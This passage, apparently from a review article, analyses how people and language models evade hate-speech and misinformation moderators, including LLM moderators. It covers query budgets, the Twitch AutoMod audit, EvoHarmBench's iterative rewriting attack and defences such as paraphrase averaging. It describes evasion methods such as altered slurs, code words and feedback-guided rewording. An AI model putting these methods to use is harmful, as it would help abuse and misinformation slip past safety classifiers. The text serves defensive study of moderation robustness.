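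A platform can lower the chance further by treating an account more strictly after each violation. But an evader who discovers which word matters has a better chance on the next attempt. 0.72 is therefore only a reference point, and a tester has to make the repeated attempts to measure the actual chance.

### Fifty queries against misinformation classifiers

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack designed to work with few queries. The paper studies misinformation, not hate speech. Platforms don't disclose how many posts they allow, but the paper cites estimates of 10 to 100 a day, and its main tests gave the attacker 50 queries per text.

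TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text. The full version splits each rephrasing into small changes, tries them in combination and keeps the five most promising results at each step. A simpler version submits the rephrasings whole. The table compares TREPAT's success rate against BERT classifiers on four tasks with that of BERT-ATTACK, an older attack that replaces single words. An attack counts as successful if it changes the classifier's decision, whether or not the text keeps its meaning.

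| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 19% | 30% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it begins by removing each word in turn, like the greedy search on the pineapple sentence. With 709 words to test and 50 queries, it ran out of queries before it could change anything.

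The team also tried budgets of 10, 100 and 250 queries, but compared these using a score that multiplies success by two measures of similarity to the original text. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the older attacks from 10 to 100 queries. An attack designed for unlimited queries showed an advantage only at 250. Two linguists also compared successful texts from TREPAT and the best older attack. In the cases where they chose one, they preferred TREPAT's for preserving meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task.

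Even TREPAT has more information than a real poster would, because it uses the classifier's exact score to choose between changes. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that users would typically see only a decision. They kept the score partly so that the tool would be useful to platforms but not directly to attackers.

The success rates can't be applied to hate speech. The language models often produced euphemisms instead of crude or offensive text, which would be a bigger problem when the offensive part is the message. But most hateful posts are short, and the short texts were much easier to alter within 50 queries.

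### Commercial scoring services

Public scoring services give an attacker the most information for the least money. In their 2024 audit of five such services, Hartmann and colleagues could send one query a second to Perspective and 25 a second to OpenAI, both for free. Microsoft charged 40 cents per thousand queries. The 329 queries of HateBench's strongest attack would take five and a half minutes on Perspective and cost nothing. Operators of scoring services expect to receive hateful text, so they have no reason to punish a customer for sending it. The team sent five million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to the slower services.

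But a service's score alone does not determine a platform's decision, because each platform sets its own threshold, and that choice can matter more than the model. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit, machine-written hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts at the threshold used in the evaluation. Yet in random pairs of one hateful and one harmless text, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. A site with a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

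An evader who knows that a site uses Perspective doesn't need to know the site's threshold, because they can keep rewording the post until it scores far below any plausible one. Not knowing which model the site uses is a bigger obstacle. Large platforms often run their own models, and a scoring service is then only a surrogate for them. The platform may also take the account's history into account, which no outside service can reproduce.

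### A live audit of Twitch

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested a working platform instead. Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat, and its AutoMod tool holds back messages that appear to break the rules the streamer has chosen. The researchers opened their own channels, where no outside viewers saw the hateful messages. One program posted the messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod blocked and why.

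They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Content | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts written to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real implicit hate | 94% | 3% |
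| All four | | 78% | 16% |

Two of the datasets consist mainly of implicit hate and a third was meant to be difficult, so the overall figure doesn't measure how much hate AutoMod misses in ordinary chats. But its miss rate on SBIC is high even though the researchers counted only the comments with the highest offensiveness rating. The commercial services did better on SBIC. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed 55% of its hateful texts and Amazon's service 25%, although the two teams selected and labelled the texts differently.

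AutoMod seems to depend heavily on slurs. The team replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod then caught all of them. Even at a moderate setting, it also blocked 89.5% of a set of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or empower people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses.

The filter-aware test assumed an evader who knows about this dependence. The researchers chose 50 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o alter each in six ways, such as changing the spelling or adding punctuation. AutoMod caught every unaltered version, but its recall fell to as low as 4% for some kinds of alteration. Recall stayed much higher for a few very common slurs. The researchers didn't test whether people could still read the altered text, so the evasion success rate of up to 96% may include text that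 people couldn't read.

The evader in this test needed to know only one general fact about the moderator, and used no search or scores. Ordinary users could guess that fact by watching which messages disappear, so limiting feedback gives little protection against a weakness this simple.

The audit also provides a rare measurement of how many accounts repeated testing requires. Twitch kept banning the researchers' programs, even though they respected its rate limits, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts to send about 300,000 messages. That is one account per 10,000 messages, far fewer accounts than Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate of one per seven flagged posts. The team suspects that Twitch's fraud protection, rather than the hateful content, triggered the bans. A channel's owner can also see AutoMod's stated reasons, so an evader with a private channel could learn more than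 someone posting in another person's chat.

Even the channel's owner could not see what happened to certain messages, most of them containing particular slurs, which appeared neither in the chat nor among AutoMod's decisions. Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented filter removes them before they reach AutoMod. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the team sent all 100 again mixed with harmless ones. Resending a blocked message unchanged would therefore achieve nothing, but a wording that gets through once should keep working until Twitch updates the tool.

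### Do real attackers need sophisticated searches?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers spend too much effort on attacks that real attackers have no reason to use. With a security company's help, they looked at phishing pages that its commercial detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. There were 9,174 such pages, and the team read about 4,600 before finding 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. These used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo or leaving out the name of the company they imitated. The team found no sign of the gradient calculations common in research, but says it can't rule them out without asking the attackers.

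The sample contains only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would not include an attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was safe. Still, the sample fits the evidence from TikTok and Roblox, where people mostly guessed, copied each other or tried variants by hand.

A contest in the same paper shows that query counts can be a misleading measure of effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned scores. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 won, but its two members took the full 42 days and had decided to save queries after seeing how few a rival had used. One person working alone had finished by day 12 with 608. The team with 9,982 probably automated the work and may have put in the least human effort.

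*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have, but also that every kind of attack the survey covered could apply somewhere.

Facebook's layers protect it better against spam than against hate speech. A spammer has to post in bulk, which exposes automated behaviour and fake accounts. Someone who types one hateful comment from their own long-standing account passes through the first three layers as a normal user, so only the content classifier can block the comment. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations at this last layer to come from real users acting on a small scale.

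Supporters of adaptive attack tests reply that evaders share what works, so the number of attempts one person can make is the wrong measure. If 300 people each try a different wording once, the community has made 300 attempts and nobody has more than one violation. Only one of them has to succeed and tell the others. The coded names in Operation Google spread across Twitter within days, and TikTok creators routinely copy substitutes from each other. A technically skilled person could also use a scoring service to search for wording that evades moderation, then publish the result for people who couldn't run the search themselves.

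Sharing helps posters only so much, because the platform can also see a popular wording and add it to the training data. A community of posters also searches much less efficiently than an algorithm. Its members don't divide up the possibilities, they often misread why a post disappeared, and they see mainly the successes. They may learn less from 300 uncoordinated attempts than from 30 queries to a scoring service. Still, sharing weakens the claim that strict limits on each account are enough.

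### What platform data would show

Platforms already have the records needed to measure this. For a random sample of removed posts, they could count how often the same person tried again within a few days, how much the wording changed each time, and whether a later version stayed up. Human reviewers would have to judge whether that version still broke the rule, since some people respond to a removal by dropping the insult. The results would give a realistic query budget and show whether the chance of passing rises with each attempt, as it should if people are learning.

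To measure sharing, a platform could trace how many other accounts reused wordings that got past the moderator, and how soon. It could also test how much feedback helps evaders by telling some randomly chosen users exactly why it removed their post and giving others only a general notice. If the first group then evaded the moderator more often, the platform could weigh that harm against the explanation's value to people whose posts it removed by mistake.

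If the records showed that most people give up after one or two removals and that successful wordings rarely spread, an attack with hundreds of scored queries would greatly exaggerate the risk from ordinary posters, though not from organised campaigns. If they showed instead that copied wordings make up much of the hate that gets through, testers should set the query budget for the whole community rather than for one account.

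## Does a good score on a fixed test predict resistance to an adaptive evader?

Even if a fixed test correctly ranks the moderation systems a company is considering, it may badly underestimate how many posts will get past them once people start rewording what they write.

Few researchers have tested the same moderator against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Rusert and colleagues came close with the BERT classifier that completely resisted four simple alterations but lost at least 18 points of recall to a greedy search. *EvoHarmBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale, using the same posts and moderation instructions in both tests.

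### How EvoHarmBench works

A team at Alibaba collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. A language model selected posts that seemed deliberately disguised, and experts recorded which rule each one broke, what it meant in plain language and how its writer had disguised it. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that steers people to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

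The team grouped posts with similar messages and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. For each cluster, the attack searches for one written strategy that gets as many of its posts as possible past the moderator.

On the pineapple platform, a cluster might contain 20 posts praising the banned topping, and the strategy might be to refer to it by a nickname. A language model rewrites all 20 posts using that strategy. The moderator blocks or allows each rewrite and gives a reason. The language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how well a person could still recognise the original message. It also assesses whether the rewrites were too obvious or too obscure, and proposes a new strategy. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same 20 posts. The attack runs for twelve rounds of revision. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does all the rewriting, rating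 and revising, so that only the moderator differs between tests.

The attack success rate is the share of rewrites that the moderator passes and that a language model rates at least 3 for readability. People checked only a sample of these ratings.

The attack uses a finer score than success rate to choose between strategies. A blocked rewrite gets 0, and one that passes with a rating of *r* gets (*r* − 1)/4. Suppose three of four rewrites pass, with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, and the moderator blocks the other. The strategy's score is the average, (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or about 0.44. Its success rate is 50%, because the rewrite rated 2 is too obscure to count.

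### Similar rankings, much higher miss rates

The table shows the results for seven leading models. The last column covers only abuse, the category closest to hate speech.

| Moderator | Missed, unaltered | Attack success after adaptation | Attack success, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
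| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The moderators missed about four in ten unaltered posts but eight in ten after adaptation, so the test on unaltered posts underestimated how many they would miss under attack. The eight in ten include posts that had already passed unaltered. If all of those still passed, the attack got about 68% of the others through.

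The ranking, however, hardly changes. Only the top three models switch places, and after adaptation they are effectively tied, within 0.2 points of each other. Across the seven models, overall scores before and after adaptation have a correlation of 0.88. The fixed test did exaggerate GPT-5.5's advantage over Claude, as its 4.5-point lead disappeared after adaptation.

Part of this agreement may come from how strict each model is. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure false positives, as the team acknowledges. A model that flags more of everything would do better in both columns. A company that chose GPT-5.5 based on these results might get a moderator that understands disguised posts better, or one that also removes more harmless posts.

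Abuse was harder to get through than the other categories, possibly because disguising an insult weakens it, while a disguised gambling advertisement still works if readers can tell where to go. The results for unaltered posts are not broken down by category, so it isn't clear how much of the 62.5% is due to adaptation.

The fixed test poorly predicted which posts were most at risk. In the ten most vulnerable clusters, 86% to 94% of posts got through after adaptation. Yet the models had missed at most 33% of the same posts unaltered, less than their average across all clusters. In two of the ten clusters, no model missed any unaltered posts. A developer who used the fixed test to prioritize fixes would have left these clusters until last.

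The gap can be much smaller on other tasks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests a detector that looks for hidden commands in text read by AI agents. In one set of experiments, no fixed attack succeeded, while an adaptive attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The fixed score still overstated the detector's resistance, but a developer who expected misses to rise to EvoHarmBench's level would have greatly overestimated them.

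### How much depends on the attacker

The team repeated the attack on Gemini, replacing DeepSeek with other language models. With readability again required, the success rate fell from 73.0% with DeepSeek to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. For abuse alone, it fell from 48.3% to 24.0% and 1.2%, respectively.

GPT-5.5 did so badly mainly because, for 79.5% of requests, it refused, returned a warning or wrote something that broke no rule. A test that used GPT-5.5 as the attacker and reported only the final score would have made Gemini look very robust.

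The result for Qwen3-32B is also less reassuring than it seems. Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so twelve rounds of adaptation seem to have added less than three percentage points. But the attack replaces every post, including those that would have passed unchanged, and a replacement that is blocked or unreadable counts as a failure. A sensible evader would leave a post alone if it would already pass. Counting a post as missed if either the original or the rewrite succeeds, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for combining attacks, would give a better estimate of the risk.

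The language model also rates the rewrites for readability, so changing the model may have changed how strictly they were rated. To compare attackers fairly, the team could use one model, or people, to rate all the rewrites.

In another check, the team took 1,000 final rewrites tuned against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. The rewrites were 66% to 73% as successful against these moderators as against the one they were tuned on. Comparing these results with the earlier ones roughly shows how much an evader gains from access to the moderator itself. The middle column below averages the results for rewrites tuned against each of the other two moderators.

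| Moderator | Missed, unaltered | Rewrites tuned against another moderator | Rewrites tuned against this moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 50.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 51.4% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 54.2% | 73.0% |

Between 41% and 47% of the increase remained when the attack had received no feedback from the moderator in question, and the rest came only with tuning against that moderator. Someone who can't experiment on a platform could therefore still gain a good deal by practising on a commercial language model. The percentages are approximate because the middle column uses samples and the others use all the posts.

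### Why the misses doubled

The writers of EvoHarmBench's unaltered posts had already disguised them, and the team chose these posts because they had got past a platform's moderation. The rise from 38.4% to 80.3% therefore measures the effect of further rewriting, not the full difference between plain and evasive posts.

The team could measure that difference by running the same moderators on the plain meaning that the experts already wrote down for every post. If the moderators missed 5% of these plain versions, for example, the original disguises would account for about 33 percentage points of the final miss rate and the adaptive attack for another 42.

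The 42 points could have several causes. A language model rewrote the posts, which might have helped even on the first try. The attack also tried up to 13 strategies per cluster and kept the best, which may have done well partly by chance. Finally, the attack used the moderator's answers to improve the next strategy, which is what makes it adaptive.

The team plots success after each round, starting with the first strategy, before any revision. Success rises quickly in the early rounds and then levels off. The early rise suggests that a single rewrite can't explain the whole increase. It doesn't prove that the attack learned from feedback, because keeping the best of several random tries produces a similar curve. For example, if each strategy's success rate on a cluster were equally likely to be anything from 30% to 80%, regardless of the strategies before it, the best rate so far would average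 55% after one strategy, 70% after four and 76% after 13.

An experiment could separate the effects of rewriting, repetition and feedback by giving another attacker the same rewriting model and the same 13 strategies per cluster, but withholding the results until it had tried them all. The attacker would then keep the best strategy. Suppose the moderators missed 38% of the unaltered posts, 55% after one rewrite, 70% after the best of 13 tries without feedback and 80% after the full attack. Rewriting would account for 17 percentage points, repetition for 15 and feedback for 10. With those results, a platform would gain more by limiting repeated attempts than by hiding its reasons for removing a post.

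*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) uses part of this design. Language models repeatedly rewrote true and deceptive statements to reverse a lie-detection classifier's verdict, guided by their previous attempts. The study also includes a plain rewriting condition, which helps separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of targeting the classifier. Isolating the value of feedback would require another condition with the same number of attempts but no feedback.

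EvoHarmBench also gives the attack more feedback than most posters get, because the attack receives the moderator's written reason for each decision. Testing 13 strategies on a cluster of 25 posts takes about 325 submissions, which is more like a group of people sharing their results than one person trying to get one post past moderation.

The attack chooses its strategies and measures their success on the same posts. With as few as five posts in a cluster, a strategy might score best only because it happens to suit those posts. That doesn't matter to an evader who only wants those posts to get through, but the team presents the strategies as reusable. To test this, researchers would have to apply them to similar posts that the attack had not seen.

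The moderators' instructions may also have widened the gap. The models were told to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient and warned against removing legitimate content. The team argues that leniency alone can't explain the increase, because the instructions were the same before and after adaptation. However, the same instructions can have a larger effect on disguised posts. A moderator that requires clear evidence will still catch "Pineapple makes every pizza better", but it can miss a well-disguised version that lacks such evidence. Stricter instructions might catch many more of the rewrites but also produce more false positives. Researchers could test this by adding harmless posts and repeating both tests with instructions of varying strictness.

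### Training on known evasions

Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the moderator on examples of it, but an adaptive evader can switch to a different attack.

*EvoHarmBench* includes a limited test of training. The team trained three small open models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful, and reran the adaptive attack. With readability required, the attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B (91.2% to 91.4%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (90.6% to 92.5%). In repeated runs on a small set of clusters, the untrained models' results typically varied by less than a percentage point, so Qwen3-4B's small improvement is probably real.

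We can learn little from these results about training on evasions, because the team describes the 5,000 posts only as ordinary labelled content. The attack was also so successful against the untrained models that their scores had little room to get worse. The team did not report how well these models handled the unaltered posts, so we can't tell whether training improved their scores on a fixed test without improving their resistance to an adaptive attack.

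An older project, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), offers better evidence. The team paid 20 trained annotators to write texts that would fool a hate speech classifier. The annotators worked in four rounds of about 10,000 texts each, and the team retrained the classifier after each of the first three. Researchers later used the resulting dataset, DynaHate, along with others, to audit Twitch.

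In round 1, the annotators relied on their own ideas and saw at once whether each text had fooled the classifier. In round 2, they also had a list of known weaknesses to exploit. From round 2 on, half the texts were copies edited slightly to reverse the correct label, and the annotators wrote these without feedback. In rounds 3 and 4, they took inspiration from real hateful posts. The texts could be hateful or harmless, so the annotators were looking for false alarms as well as misses.

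The table shows F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, on texts from each round that the team had kept out of training.

| Training data | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

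Training on round 1 doubled the score on other texts from that round but did not improve it on rounds 3 and 4. A developer who tested the new classifier only on round 1 texts would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Adding round 2 helped far more, raising the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points, although the annotators wrote those texts later. A classifier trained on round 2 alone did about as well on them, so the improvement did not require the hundreds of thousands of texts in the existing datasets. The edited pairs may have trained the classifier to rely on meaning instead of particular words. The list of weaknesses may also have led the annotators to write more varied texts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that training on known tricks can help against new ones.

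The gains then slowed. The share of texts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in rounds 2, 3 and 4. For hateful texts alone, the shares were 49.2%, 29.7%, 35.1% and 31.7%, so nearly all the improvement after round 2 was on harmless texts. The classifier may have improved more than these figures show, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder texts.

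Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The last classifier missed about 5% of HateCheck's hateful cases, but 31.7% of the hateful texts that annotators wrote to challenge it in round 4. This is strong evidence that a classifier can score well on a fixed test and still have serious weaknesses, even after several rounds of training against human opponents.

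The HateCheck score may also be too high because the classifier was trained on similar problems. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the weaknesses on the round 2 list resembled those that HateCheck tests. They also found 21 texts that matched HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation, though that is too few to explain the improvement directly.

The classifier also learned the habits of individual annotators, as classifiers trained on a few prolific users' posts can. Its round 2 scores dropped substantially when the team kept some annotators' texts out of the training data. For the results in the table, the team therefore took about half of each test set from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Tests of moderators trained against automated attacks need the same precaution, because a moderator might learn to recognise one language model's style of rewriting.

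*RADAR* (2026) trains a fake news detector over repeated rounds against a language model that rewrites articles to fool it. After each attempt, the attacker receives a written critique that points out suspicious passages, and its improved articles become training data for the detector. The final test includes fake news from an attacker that was not used in training. The paper describes the result as initial evidence that the detector learned to do more than recognise the attacker it trained against. A harder test would let the new attacker adapt to the finished detector.

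### Defences meant to work against any attack

Because training on one attack may not help against another, some researchers try to build defences that don't depend on knowing the attack. Chai and colleagues assume that an evader can change a post's wording but has to keep its meaning. Their system uses a language model to write several paraphrases of each incoming post. A classifier scores the original and all the paraphrases, and the system acts on the average score. If an evader finds one unusual wording that fools the classifier, the paraphrases will probably counteract it.

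Suppose the pineapple platform's moderator scores a disguised post at 0.4, below the 0.7 threshold for demotion. If four paraphrases of the post in ordinary language score 0.85, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, the average of all five scores is 0.76, and the platform demotes the post.

The team tested this defence on tweets about news events, using a BERT classifier that labelled each tweet as a rumour or not. The table shows the success rates of four attacks, measured without separately requiring that people could read the altered text. Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data.

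| Defence | Letter changes | Word changes | Rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Averaged paraphrases | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Averaged paraphrases, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

The highest number in each row matters most, because an evader can choose the attack. Adversarial training lowered it only from 75.0% to 63.4%, while the paraphrases and five classifiers together lowered it to 19.7%.

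In a second experiment, the team gave the five classifiers different weights and trained the whole system on three of the attacks. Those attacks then succeeded 10.6% of the time, and the fourth, which the system had not seen, succeeded 13.2% of the time. Without adversarial training, the rates were 13.6% and 16.8%. Training on known attacks therefore helped about as much against the new attack as against the known ones. However, the new attack may not have been very unfamiliar, because it relied partly on replacing words with synonyms, as one of the known attacks did.

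None of the four attacks was designed to defeat the paraphrasing step, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a determined evader. An evader who knew about the step could look for wording that stays disguised after a language model paraphrases it.

It would also be expensive. With ten paraphrases and five classifiers, the system would need 55 scores for every post, as well as a language model to write the paraphrases. A platform could save money by using it only for posts near the threshold, but would miss any post disguised well enough to get a very low score.

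*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of such defences, notes that they concentrate on synthetic and disguised text. The systems that then recommend, retrieve or personalise that text remain difficult to protect. A classifier could therefore do well in a laboratory while the platform still spreads the posts that the classifier misses.

Code words are a more basic problem for this defence, because the paraphrases can preserve a coded meaning only if the language model detects it. If "submarine" is code for pineapple and the model interprets it literally, it will write ten paraphrases about submarines, and the classifiers will pass them all.

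## Do readers still understand the evasive version?

An altered post is a successful evasion only if people still understand it. A string of random symbols would get past most moderators, but it wouldn't convey the original message. Every attack success rate therefore depends on how the researchers checked whether the meaning survived.

To understand a disguised post, a reader has to read the characters, work out the intended message and judge whether that message is harmful. Wang and colleagues tested these steps separately in language models. People can fail at any of them. Annotators identified over 99% of SinoGlyphBench's altered characters, but that completed only the first step, just as someone who can read the word "submarine" may not know that it is being used as a code word for pineapple.

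### Similarity scores

The easiest check involves no people. An embedding model turns the original and the altered text into lists of numbers, and the attack rejects any version whose numbers differ too much from the original's. TextFooler, the most successful attack in HateBench, uses this kind of check, but its limits can be too loose. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes how TextFooler changed a review that called a film "riveting" and "romantic" into one that called it "baffling" and "sappy". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack even though the new label was correct.

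Altered characters can cause the opposite error. Embedding models also work on tokens, so a disguise that confuses the moderator may lower the similarity score of a readable text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a Chinese phrase scored 0.67 with its characters split into components and 0.58 with look-alike symbols from other scripts, where 1 means identical. A third version, which the team considers hard to read, scored only slightly lower, at 0.54. But when annotators compared the first two styles in 200 pairs, they preferred the look-alikes in 148 cases and the split characters in only 20.

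### Ratings by people

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether two word-substitution attacks preserved the meaning of a passage. They proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how "similar" two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

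The team then tightened TextFooler's limits until people roughly agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The stricter version also included a grammar checker, but removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. Removing the stricter limit on word similarity raised the success rate to 53–87%.

This 2020 result is a good reason to distrust unchecked success rates, but it doesn't mean word substitution hardly ever works against hate speech moderators. Strict limits discard good substitutes along with bad ones. Evaders also don't need flawless prose. Morris and colleagues compare evasive text to an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know it has been altered but don't mind as long as the meaning survives. In HateBench, TextFooler still got most texts past the moderators when it couldn't replace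 the names of groups, and nearly all the sampled texts stayed as hateful as before. Staying hateful is an easier test than keeping the same meaning, but it is closer to what a platform needs to know.

### Language models as judges

Paying people to rate thousands of texts is expensive, so many researchers now use a language model to check whether the meaning was preserved. This can work well for ordinary rewording. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged 150 examples. The model's chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, about the same as the agreement between the two people (0.63).

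*Brittlebench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.68 on paraphrases, but its judge found only five failures among 2,400 texts. With so few failures, the agreement score is weak evidence that the judge could detect lost meaning if it were common. Judges can also be too lenient. In *SECA* (2025), the model accepted every text that either of two people accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the texts the model accepted and the other rejected 32%.

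Unlike these studies, *EvoHarmBench* used text disguised to get past a moderator, and its judge performed much worse. To test the readability threshold, a rating of 3 out of 5, the team had two people assess whether each of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation still conveyed the original harmful message. A supervisor made the final decision.

| Judge's rating | People recognised the harm | People did not | Total |
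|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Below 3 | 128 | 38 | 166 |

The threshold had a precision of 83.8% (228 of 272) and a recall of 64% (228 of 356), so the attack success rate left out many rewrites that people could understand. People recognised the harm in 77% of the rewrites that the judge rejected, only slightly less than in those it accepted. The judge's accuracy was 60.7%, while calling every rewrite harmful would have given 81.3%. The agreement between the judge and the people was only about 0.07 after correcting for chance.

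The table doesn't support the team's conclusion that its published success rates are a conservative lower limit. The average success rate against the leading models, with readability required, was 80.3%. If people would recognise the harm in 83.8% of those successes, the rate falls to 67%. Counting rewrites that were rejected as unreadable yet understood by people would raise it, but to no more than 82%, even if the moderators had blocked nothing. It would return to 80.3% only if the moderators had blocked fewer than 3% of all rewrites. The published average is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, assuming that the checked sample is typical of those models. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% of posts that the same models missed before any rewriting.

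The recall of 64% also depends on how the team chose its sample, which had equal numbers of rewrites rated above and below the threshold. If low ratings were rarer among all the rewrites that passed than in this sample, the judge's real recall was higher.

EvoHarmBench's judge also has an advantage over real readers, because it gets the original post along with the rewrite. A user who sees only "The spiky one improves every slice" may have no idea what it means, but anyone who has just read "Pineapple makes every pizza better" can guess.

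### The trade-off between evasion and comprehension

Fillies and colleagues treat evasion as a balance between losing the moderator and losing the readers. They assume that as a writer alters more of a text, the share of readers who understand it follows a logistic curve, which starts high, drops steeply in the middle and levels off near zero:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*a*(*d* − *b*)</sup>).

Here *d* is the amount of alteration, such as the number of words changed, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *d* equals *b*, half of the readers understand the text, and with any more alteration most do not. Fillies and colleagues call this threshold the Majority Understandable Modulation point. They use the same kind of curve for detection, and suggest that an evader will look for the amount of alteration that maximises the product of the share of readers who understand and the chance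 of escaping detection.

The table shows an invented case in which half of the readers no longer understand a post when four words are altered, and the moderator misses half of the posts when two words are altered. Both curves have a steepness of 1.5.

| Words altered | Readers who understand | Posts that pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
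| 3 | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 18% | 99% | 18% |

This evader should alter three words. With five altered, 99% of the posts would pass moderation, and a study that ignored readability would report that as the success rate, but few people would understand the posts.

Code words offered a worse trade-off between evading detection and being understood in the team's 700 altered COVID-19 statements. A single code word cut GPT-4o-mini's correct reconstructions to 40%, and only about 7% of such statements would pass, according to the fitted detection curve. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 3% would both pass and be reconstructed correctly. With more code words, the model could reconstruct almost none of the statements.

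Comprehension failed before detection in all seven models. They lost half of the meaning at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words but still detected most of the misinformation until there were at least 1.7. (The paper puts GPT-4o-mini's halfway point for detection at 2.7 code words in one place and 3.7 in another, but the higher figure would only widen the gap.)

In this experiment, the models that acted as moderators also acted as readers, and no people took part. A reconstruction counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original wording, so restoring "illness" as "disease" would have counted as a failure even though it preserved the meaning. People who already know a code word would do much better than these models, while someone scrolling quickly might do worse. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that they still need experiments with people.

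Tests with real readers suggest that text can evade moderation and still be fairly easy to understand. In the Chinese test suite by Yang and colleagues, people rated the readability of sound-alikes at 4.2 out of 5 on average, above the overall average of 3.94, yet o3-mini caught a smaller share of these than of any other alteration. Characters split into components were harder to read, at 3.5, and easier for the model to catch. In the 2026 study of visual layout by Yang and colleagues, most people still recognised the harmful message, but moderators caught almost none of the texts.

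### Terms that only insiders know

The point at which most readers lose the meaning depends on who the readers are. Suppose 1,000 members of a group use a code word that 95% of them understand, on a platform where only 5% of the other 100,000 users understand it. If the writer only wanted to reach the group, the word worked for 95% of the intended readers. But only about 6% of a random sample of users would know it, so a researcher using that sample might conclude that the evasion had failed.

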